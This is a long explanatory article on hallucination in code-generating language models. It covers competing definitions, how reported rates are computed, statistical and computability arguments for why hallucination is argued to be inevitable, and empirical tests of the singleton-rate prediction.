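# Hallucination in code-generating language models: why it is argued to be inherent, how often it happens, and what testing, retrieval and other checks achieve

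## What counts as a hallucination in generated code

Code written by a large language model sometimes depends on a software library that nobody ever published, or on a command that a real library does not have. Researchers call these code hallucinations. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to psychology, where it means perceiving something that is absent. Researchers disagree about what else the term should cover, and published rates depend heavily on the definition used.

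### Tokens, packages and functions

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of text and code.

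Generating code token by token does not involve looking anything up. A model can reproduce a name that appeared thousands of times in its training text, but it can also assemble one that only resembles real names. In the Communications of the ACM article *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, the security researcher Joseph Spracklen describes how this can go wrong partway through a package name. Because the list of real packages is finite, the first few tokens may already rule out all of them, so that any way of completing the name produces an invented one.

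Programs rely heavily on other people's code. A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install by name from a registry, which is a public catalogue of packages. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyPI held 604,814 packages and npm 3,391,235 in January 2025. Almost anyone can add a package under any name not already taken. An `import` line makes an installed package available to a program, which can then call the package's functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and set their parameters (named inputs that control how the job is done). A library's API is the set of functions, parameters and types it offers to other code.

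### One function, four faults

The Python function below reads a table of users from a file and scrambles, or "hashes", their passwords for safe storage. The package `pandas` is real and widely used for tables of data. Krishna and colleagues give `securehashlib` as an example of a plausible name for a package that does not exist.

```python
import pandas as pd
import securehashlib                             # invented package

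def hashed_passwords(path):
    users = pd.read_csv(path, skip_blank=True)   # invented parameter
    users = users.remove_nulls()                 # invented function
    passwords = list(users["password"])
    for i in range(len(passwords) - 1):          # off-by-one bug
        passwords[i] = securehashlib.secure_hash(passwords[i])
    return passwords
```

The package error shows up first. If PyPI has nothing under that name, the install command fails, and a developer who skips the installation gets a `ModuleNotFoundError` when Python reaches the second line. But someone may have registered the name in the meantime. Attackers do this with names that models tend to invent, a practice known as slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds and the attacker's code runs.

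The invented parameter and function can stay hidden longer, because Python does not check the names inside a function until the function runs. On the first call, Python stops at `read_csv` with a `TypeError`, since the real parameter is `skip_blank_lines`. Once that is corrected, the next line fails with an `AttributeError`, since the pandas function for dropping incomplete rows is `dropna`.

The loop runs without raising an error. Python's `range` already leaves out its end point, so subtracting one makes the loop skip the last user, whose password stays in plain text. Someone has to notice this or write a test that checks the last entry.

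### Competing definitions

Under the widest definition, all four faults are hallucinations. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, apply the word to any generated code that looks plausible but does not run as expected or does not meet its requirements. They reason that code has value only once it runs and passes its tests. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, still use the word this widely. They equate hallucination with functionally incorrect code because, they argue, only the failure matters in practice, not its cause. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, go further by including security weaknesses and useless leftover code, which a program can contain and still pass every test.

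This usage is too broad to distinguish hallucinations from other bugs, because it also covers nearly everything human programmers get wrong. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that most categories of bug in AI-written code also appear in hand-written code, and singles out hallucination as particularly relevant to AI-written code.

It also affects which remedies look useful. Voronkova and colleagues put logic errors at about 78% of incorrect code and conclude that static analysis, which checks code without running it, is of little help. In their tests on programs from DeepSeek-Coder, a small model released in 2023, the static checker Pylint scored between 52.8 and 61.2 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. That is roughly what one would expect if most of the errors are like the loop above, where every name is real. Pylint scored best on BigCodeBench, a set of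 tasks that rely heavily on libraries.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, take a middle position. They want to separate failures to retain or recall a fact from failures of reasoning, but the finished code does not show which occurred. They therefore count code as hallucinated when it has an "explicit semantic conflict" with an established fact, whether that fact comes from the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge. In one of their examples, the task specifies that the second value of a number sequence is 3. A program that sets this value to 1 fails because of a hallucination, while a program that gets the starting values right but reads an entry it has not yet computed fails because of a reasoning error.

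The narrow definitions require code to refer to something that does not exist. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Delulu*, recognise four kinds of hallucination, each tied to its own Python error: invented imports, invented methods (functions attached to an object, like `remove_nulls`), invented parameters and undefined variables. They ran every example to confirm that it produces the expected error, and they excluded off-by-one errors and other logic faults because judging those takes project-specific tests or human raters. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, use a textbook definition of hallucination, an answer unfaithful to the facts of the world, and treat existing libraries and their APIs as the relevant facts. They consider a syntax error more like a grammatical mistake than a hallucination.

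These definitions do not nest neatly inside one another, as a few cases show:

| Fault | Tian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Erfanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports a package that does not exist | yes | yes | yes |
| Loop stops one step early | yes | no | no |
| Returns "OK" where the task asked for "SUCCESS" | yes | yes | no |
| Contains a line that can never run, but gives correct results | no | yes | no |

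Even a single paper can mix definitions. Gao and colleagues define code hallucination by its reliance on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements, yet their categories include writing one real sorting algorithm when the user asked for another. The disagreement seems to lie mostly in the rules, because human annotators agree well once they share a written set. Liu's annotators scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

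### The debugger test

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, offer a practical way to tell a hallucination from an ordinary bug. They ask whether a perfect debugger, who can repair any mistake, could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. The loop error is an ordinary bug by this test, because deleting the `- 1` leaves everything the code refers to unchanged. `securehashlib` is a hallucination because it has to be replaced with a real package. `remove_nulls` and `skip_blank` are also hallucinations, since fixing them changes what the code refers to, even though the repair to the parameter is only six characters long.

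The test also applies to claims about code. Dasu and colleagues give the example of a program said to implement "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring", a fictional method for quickly splitting large numbers into their factors. The program may run, but the claim is false and no change to the code can make it true. Such hallucinations were common when Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models requests that cannot be met. In 43% of the hallucinated responses, the code used only real packages and functions, and the false part was in a comment, a function name or the explanation.

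A real function used for the wrong purpose is harder to classify. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, call this intent misuse and distinguish it from hallucination. In their example, a program has to find the farthest point from a reference point, which requires the length of a vector, but the model writes `np.abs`, which returns the absolute value of each coordinate separately. The debugger test is awkward to apply literally here, because the repair does replace one reference with another, so Dasu and colleagues add a rule. The case is an ordinary error if the chosen function could meet the requirement under some reading, and a hallucination if the model's output describes the function as doing something it does not do. A comment stating that `np.abs` returns a vector's length would make this example a hallucination.

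The test has another weakness when applied to a user's own project. If generated code calls a helper function that the project lacks, a perfect debugger could write the helper. The test is clear-cut only for things the developer cannot supply, such as other people's packages.

Whether a package counts as existing also depends on the date and the registry checked. Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if it was registered only after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned of it. *PackMonitor* (2026) includes packages from the wrong ecosystem in its definition, such as a JavaScript package recommended for Python. A recommended name can also match a real package by accident. Dasu and colleagues report that the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The `pywfm` on PyPI is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

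From here on, "code hallucination" means generated code, or an accompanying claim, that relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true. If everything the code refers to is real, a fault in it is a bug.

### What a reported rate divides by

Suppose a model answers ten requests and its answers mention 50 packages in total. Six answers work. Two fail because of ordinary bugs. The other two fail because of invented packages: one names four packages, three of them invented, and the other names two, one of them invented. All of the following are then correct:

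| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages among all package mentions | 4 / 50 | 8% |
| Invented share within each answer, averaged over answers | (3/4 + 1/2) / 10 | 12.5% |
| Answers with at least one invented package | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Answers that fail for any reason (the wide definition) | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Failed answers that contain an invented package | 2 / 4 | 50% |

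Published papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Krishna and colleagues use "package hallucination rate" for the third row. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the first row or the second, which it labels "micro" and "macro". Its averaged version scores an answer with no packages as zero, so a model can lower its rate by recommending no packages.

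Measuring hallucinations as a share of failed answers is particularly misleading when judging whether a repair worked. Suppose a tool fixes both ordinary bugs in the example and one of the two answers with invented packages. The share of all answers containing an invention falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of failed answers containing one rises from 50% to 100%. Miranda-Pena and colleagues divide by all responses for their headline rate of 8.1% to 40%, but by the remaining errors for one of their repair measures, so the two cannot be compared directly.

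The definition has at least as large an effect on real data. Tian and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 33.04% for GPT-4 over 8,883 samples. Their figures imply that about seven in ten of those failures were in the logic category, and almost all of these were code that gave a wrong result. In the category for modules that do not exist or fail to load, GPT-4's rate was 0.57%, or about 3 samples out of 530. Neither rate describes everyday use, because the benchmark consists of tasks on which several models had often failed in the relevant way. Liu and colleagues found hallucinations in 36% of programs (1,134 of 3,120) from five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Only 26% of the flagged passages concerned knowledge of a library or project, and counting those alone would lower the rate to about 10% at most.

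Counting errors can also distort the measured rate. Python's standard library modules, such as `os` and `json`, need no installation and so do not appear on PyPI. Djire and colleagues show that checking names against PyPI alone misclassifies these modules as inventions and inflates Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

### Where a check can act

People can intervene at four points. Before generation, a developer can find the relevant documentation and add it to the model's input (retrieval), so that the input includes `dropna` and `skip_blank_lines`.

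In constrained decoding, software blocks tokens that a rule or list does not allow as the model generates code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues build such rules from library documentation. With a complete list of `read_csv` parameters, the software could prevent the model from ending a parameter name at `skip_blank` and force the continuation `_lines`.

After generation but before the code runs, a static checker can compare each call with the library's actual API, and a registry lookup can establish whether `securehashlib` exists. Execution, the last stage, exposes missing names only on the lines that run, and the faulty loop only if a test checks the last password. A false claim in a comment can go undetected through all four stages because Python ignores comments, so finding it takes a reader who knows the claim is false.

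## The statistical argument that a trained model must sometimes invent facts

A registry lookup or a type checker can catch an invented name once a model has written it. Several theorists have asked whether ordinary training could keep a model from ever inventing one. Their results mostly concern base models, which are language models straight after pretraining (the initial training on next-token prediction). Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training.

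### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume better conditions than any real developer has. The training documents in their setting contain no falsehoods and at most one fact each, and each is drawn independently from an unchanging source. They prove that a model that predicts such text well should still generate falsehoods, and they give a minimum rate.

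The result applies to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about who ate what for lunch, where and when. Systematic facts, such as 17 < 252395, follow from rules that a model can learn, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. Code contains both sorts. Brackets must balance as a rule of the language, but the name of the pandas parameter `skip_blank_lines` is arbitrary, because the developers could have called it `ignore_blank_lines`.

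Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. If one document is removed at random from the training data, its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared exactly once. The share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of how often a new document will state a fact that the model has never seen. If the share is 15%, about 15% of new documents will state such a fact. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and later authors call it the singleton rate.

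The argument also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole facts rather than single tokens, because very simple models can be calibrated token by token and still produce mostly gibberish.

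A model can be calibrated in this sense and still generate many false statements. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 candidate statements a probability of one in a million. It is calibrated on that group if the 1,000 statements together make up 0.1% of real text. If only one of them is true and accounts for the entire 0.1%, the model generates statements from the group exactly as often as it should, but 999 times out of 1,000 the statement is false.

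Putting these together, Kalai and Vempala show that with a probability of at least 99%

```
hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration
                     − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n
```

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually small. With 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, they come to about one percentage point. A version of the bound also holds for each type of fact separately, with its own singleton rate. The minimum could therefore be close to zero for the names of popular packages and high for the parameters of obscure ones.

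### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with a different argument that also covers prompts and abstentions (answers such as "I don't know"). They compare generating an answer with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. They show that a calibrated model that would do badly at Is-It-Valid must also generate errors.

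In this argument, the plausible outputs form a finite set, divided into valid outputs, V, and errors, E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of outputs in each. Training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂ ("p-hat"), and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

Half of the items in the Is-It-Valid test come from the distribution of training text and carry the label "valid". The other half are uniformly random picks from E and carry the label "error". Nobody has to put these items to the model as questions, because its probabilities already contain a verdict. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. The share of items that this rule misjudges is err_iiv. The theorem is then

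```
err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

The remaining symbol, δ, measures the model's miscalibration at the threshold 1/|E|. T is the set of all outputs to which the model gives a probability above this threshold. δ is the absolute difference between the total probability of T under the model and its total probability in training text.

The proof splits the outputs at the threshold, a model probability of 1/|E|. Each error above it adds more than 1/|E| to err. The same error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, because the errors share half of the test equally. Errors above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to err as to the test's error rate.

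Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid outputs to which the model gives little probability. In the training text, all the probability below the threshold is on valid outputs. The model must put the same total probability below the threshold, to within δ. But it gives each valid output there at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must go to errors.

A single question shows how the terms behave. Suppose someone asks for the name of a parameter, and the plausible outputs are the right name, "I don't know" and 200 wrong names. The source of the training text always gives the right name, though the model may not have seen it. The threshold is 1/200, and |V|/|E| is 2/200, or 0.01. Four possible models then compare as follows:

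| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right name | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 201 names | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Always gives the same wrong name | 0.5025 | 1 | −0.005 | 1 |

The model that spreads its probability evenly is calibrated and almost always wrong, with an error rate nearly equal to the bound. The model that always abstains never errs, but only because its miscalibration, δ, is as large as possible. The model that repeats one wrong name has the same δ and errs every time. A large δ therefore allows a low error rate but does not guarantee it.

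The theorem keeps the same form when there are many prompts, but its middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. Kalai and colleagues assume that the prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution.

The argument also applies to models that don't write one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so the same bound would hold for a model that produced each name in one piece. Spracklen observes that a package name's first few tokens can make it impossible to complete as a real name, but this describes only how a particular invention comes about.

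### Why training keeps δ small

Pretraining does not produce a model that always abstains, because such a model predicts text badly. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. This loss is high when the model gives that text little probability.

Suppose the outputs in group T make up 50% of training text but receive only 30% of the model's probability, so that δ is 0.2. Now multiply the model's probability for everything in T by a number s slightly above 1, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. This changes the loss by

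```
log(s·p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)) − p(T)·log s
```

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which is −0.2 here, so the loss falls as s rises. In general, the slope has magnitude δ. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model with a substantial δ cannot be at a minimum of the loss, because raising or lowering the probabilities of one group of outputs would reduce it. Training should find such a simple improvement if the model is flexible enough to make it.

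This kind of calibration is a weak requirement because δ compares only two totals at one threshold. A model that had learned nothing and gave every output the same probability would have a δ of zero. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing the share of training examples above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it.

There is some direct evidence that base models are calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs) and worse calibration afterwards. But calibration is much easier over four options than over the names of every function in every library, and Kalai and Vempala note that the GPT-4 test measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

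### Putting a number on the bound

The inequality gives no number until one knows err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues work it out for arbitrary facts. In their model, each prompt has one correct answer, which is a uniformly random choice from a list of candidates and has no connection with the answers to other prompts. Training examples either give the correct answer or abstain. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method at all produces a model with

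```
err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The central step of the proof is to imagine that chance picks the answers to unseen prompts after training has finished. This is possible because the training data contain no information about those answers. By then the model's probabilities are fixed, so its Is-It-Valid verdicts are fixed too. Against a randomly chosen answer, fixed verdicts are right half the time on average, whatever they are. The misclassification rate on unseen prompts is therefore about 1/2. The earlier bound doubles this rate, which gives the full share of unseen prompts, and the singleton rate estimates that share. The term with 2 in it allows for the two valid outputs (the right answer and the abstention), and the term with N allows for luck in sampling.

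Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples that each answer a question about the name of a rarely documented parameter, and 15 million of them are the only example for their parameter. Each question has 200 plausible wrong names, and δ is zero. These numbers are illustrative. The table also shows a data set one hundredth of the size with the same singleton rate.

| | N = 100 million | N = 1 million |
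|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 15% | 15% |
| Minus 2/200 | 1% | 1% |
| Minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 12.5% | 2.2% |

With the larger data set, a calibrated base model must give an invented name in at least 12.5% of cases. With less data, this guarantee drops to 2.2% because a smaller sample leaves more room for luck. The drop does not mean that a model with less data would invent less. At 100,000 examples the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no information.

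The bound is also fairly tight. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen prompts, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a candidate at random. By their formula, its error rate is at most about 15.1% in the larger example, so no proof could raise the bound much above the singleton rate.

### How well code fits the assumptions

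To apply the theorem to code, we must first decide when two prompts count as the same. If a prompt is the exact text before a function call, nearly all prompts are singletons, because almost every program is unique. It is more sensible to count prompts as the same when they pose the same underlying question, such as which `read_csv` parameter skips blank lines. The singleton rate depends heavily on this choice, and none of these theoretical papers measures that rate for code.

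The assumption that fits code worst is probably that answers follow no pattern. Someone who knows the pandas functions `to_csv` and `to_json` can correctly guess that there is a `to_parquet`, but the same pattern suggests `to_yaml`, which does not exist. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they recognise that a model may hallucinate less where it can learn regularities, such as people in their lunch example who eat the same thing every day. They also prove a version for cases where some unseen statements are up to r times as likely as the average one. This version multiplies the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods by r, so strong patterns can make the bound uninformative.

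Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true with one that suits patterned names better. They study scientific discovery, which would be almost impossible under the original assumption because nearly all unseen statements are false. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. If each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected number of correct guesses per hallucination lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). Suppose a library's naming conventions make each plausible function name between 20% and 50% likely to exist. These patterns improve the odds of a correct guess, but a model that guesses among the names would still invent,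 on average, between one and four names for each one it gets right.

The theorem also assumes that there is only one way to state each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact can be stated in several ways. Code fits the assumption better than ordinary prose does, since Python accepts only the exact spelling of a parameter. But many tasks have several correct solutions that use different functions, and each additional valid answer weakens the bound.

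Short lists of options cause a bigger problem. If even one prompt in the set asks whether a setting's default is `True` or `False`, that prompt has only one wrong answer, so 2/min|E| equals 2 and the bound is useless for the whole set. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions without abstention, so one would have to analyze such settings separately from open-ended names.

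Libraries also change after training ends, but the theorem treats as valid whatever the training source supports. If a library later drops a function, a model that still calls it makes no error in the theorem's sense, although the code fails. Kalai and colleagues treat differences between training and use as a further source of error, along with mistakes in the training data, which for public code surely include many calls that never worked. Both can raise the real error rate above the minimum.

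Package names fit this argument less well than obscure parameters do. Developers who publish a package usually want people to find it, so its name is likely to appear in documentation, tutorials and the import lines of other projects. Kalai and Vempala reason similarly that, because academics publicise their articles, most titles should appear several times in the training data and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations.

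In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor models could be a cause of hallucination. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would. They illustrate the general problem with a model whose input is only the two previous words. After "lost it and was completely out of", that input is "out of", so if "her mind" and "his mind" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A coding model with a similarly short input would have the same problem after `users.`, because the function that removes missing values is `dropna` for a pandas table but `drop_nulls` for a table from the Polars library.

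If package names resemble article titles in this respect, the singleton theorem explains few of the invented names. Those inventions would then be easier to prevent, because a larger or better-trained model, or one with access to a database, can overcome a poor memory. Kalai and Vempala similarly argue for consulting a database of facts during generation, even one that contains only the training data.

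### Why the result is limited to base models

Kalai and Vempala write in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, despite the title, readers should not take the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues are more explicit and head one passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample is a system that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to work out sums such as 3 + 8. It outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. The theorem allows for this because the system's δ is large, as with the always-abstaining model in the earlier table. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for a general audience, lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a misconception because models can abstain when uncertain.

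A code-generating system could likewise look up every function in an index of real libraries and decline to answer when it finds no match. Post-training can also move a model towards abstaining, because it no longer aims only at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues attribute its incomplete success partly to pass-or-fail grading, which gives no credit for abstaining.

A lookup table is of little use for programming, and *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) links this limitation to its avoidance of hallucination. The paper defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Since the training data in this framework are all true, a model cannot hallucinate without innovating. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore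 helps only if the model also stops producing statements it has not seen. More data would not solve the problem either, because Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not weaken as the training data grow. Kalai and Vempala's bound does weaken without its strictest assumption, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination.

This restricts the lookup-table escape, but less severely for code than it sounds, because much depends on what counts as a "statement". A model can write a program that nobody has written before while using only packages, functions and parameters that appeared in its training data. Such a program relies on no new facts about libraries, so the argument gives no reason to expect an invented name. Das and Srivastava also keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption does not hold for the calculator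 in the counterexample, because sums follow rules, and it holds only partly for function names that follow a pattern.

### Testing the singleton prediction

In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". Other researchers have since tested the predicted link between singletons and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appears in training.

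Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some records more than others. The hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%, half as fast as the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

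They then fine-tuned four small, older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on made-up biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they disrupted it by repeating a few training examples many times. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% and increased miscalibration. It also made the model's accuracy on direct questions level off when it would otherwise have kept improving.

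In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8% to 10%. This fits the bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not require it to. However, it makes the theory a poor guide to whether a particular intervention will work. The effects varied so much in size between models that Miao and Kearns claim only a qualitative relationship. The test is also not fully independent of the theory. The published version's reviewers include an A.K. of OpenAI and an S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

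Uzunoglu and colleagues used larger and more recent models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b. One task was to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They counted a training example as a singleton if no other example used the same combination of elements. They then built training sets of equal size with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. The test materials had entered the database after both models' original training data ended.

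More singletons led to more correct formulas for these unseen materials in both models. This held for gpt-oss-20b even when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, so greater variety in the training data does not explain it. More singletons also led to more hallucinations when Uzunoglu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the same collection as its training data. They accepted only an exact match with the recorded material, so some of the formulas they counted as wrong may be workable alternatives.

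Repeating the training data three or five times made calibration error grow with the singleton rate, and more singletons no longer led to more correct formulas. This agrees with the theory, in which miscalibration can cancel the effect of singletons.

If code behaves like chemistry in this respect, training on many rarely used libraries would make a model better at guessing real function names it has never seen, but also more likely to invent names that don't exist. To test this, researchers would need to count how often each name occurs in a model's training data and compare the counts with the model's errors. Neither Miao and Kearns nor Uzunoglu and colleagues tried this with code.

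## The computability argument and what it leaves open

Kalai and colleagues' bounds apply to base models and depend on assumptions about the training data. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly that every language model that runs on a computer must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training or prompt. Their argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program can answer at all.

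### A world built to contradict the model

Xu and colleagues set their proof in what they call a formal world. A ground truth function, f, gives every possible input text exactly one correct output. A language model is any program that finishes and gives an output for every input, so the definition covers far more than neural networks. The model trains on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and each new pair puts it into a new state. It hallucinates with respect to f if, in every one of these states, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

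This definition is broader than even the broadest definitions of code hallucination. A model counts as hallucinating if its answer differs from f on just one of infinitely many inputs, and "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer whenever f gives a different one.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions:

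| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses each bold answer on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. In this example, each model gets the other two questions right.

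The same construction works for an infinite list of models, provided that a program can produce the list. Each training state has its own row, so further training only moves a model to another row that the ground truth also contradicts. The ground truth is still computable, because a program can find the correct answer to question 500 by running the model in row 500 on that question and returning something different. Xu and colleagues note that all current models fit on such a list, because their running time grows only moderately with the length of the input. The list can also consist of a single model in all its training states, so the result holds for any individual model.

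A small change makes every model fail on infinitely many questions. For each question, the ground truth can be an answer that none of the models up to that row gives. Such an answer always exists because answers can be any text. The third model, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

### From an invented world to the real one

The theorem establishes that for every model there is a world in which it fails. This does not imply that every model fails in the actual world, where the facts were not chosen to contradict the model's answers. Xu and colleagues try to extend the result to the actual world by describing the formal world as part of it, but their proof only constructs worlds that contradict particular models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible", though it acknowledges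 that the argument assumes a ground truth outside the list of models.

Some real questions, however, require no such trick. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem into a request for a language model to predict whether some Python code with a complex loop will terminate. A model that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store corrections for those few and so solve the halting problem.

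Xu and colleagues also list problems that a program can solve, but only slowly. One is to write out every string of n letters using only "a" and "b". There are 2ⁿ such strings, so for large n the task takes longer than any current model's running time allows. They gave this task to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and none listed all 128 strings of length seven in any of three attempts.

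This result only weakly supports the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows and does not rule out success at any fixed length. The prompt also told the models not to respond with a script, which a coding model would normally write. In Python, `itertools.product("ab", repeat=7)` generates all 128 combinations.

### Infinitely many failures with little probability

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument but consider the probability that a model hallucinates on an input a user sends. They prove that enough correct training data can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, for any ground truth and any fixed distribution of inputs.

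Their proof uses a deliberately simple method, the Rote Memorizer, which stores the questions and answers from its training data and returns an empty text for everything else. In the world with infinitely many failures, a memoriser that has stored the first 20 answers cannot be any of the first 20 models on the list, because each of those gets the question with its own number wrong. Its guaranteed failures therefore start after question 20. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, the chance that they ask any question after number 20 is about one in a million.

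The drawback is that the memoriser must have seen nearly all the prompts that users are likely to send, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. There are more than 10³⁹ different texts of 20 printable characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially for any training method that makes no assumptions about how inputs relate to answers. They don't think real models need this much data, because real language has structure that a model can exploit.

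The result counters the strong reading of the diagonal argument by showing that the argument sets no minimum rate of hallucination, but it does not show that any practical model will have a low rate. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

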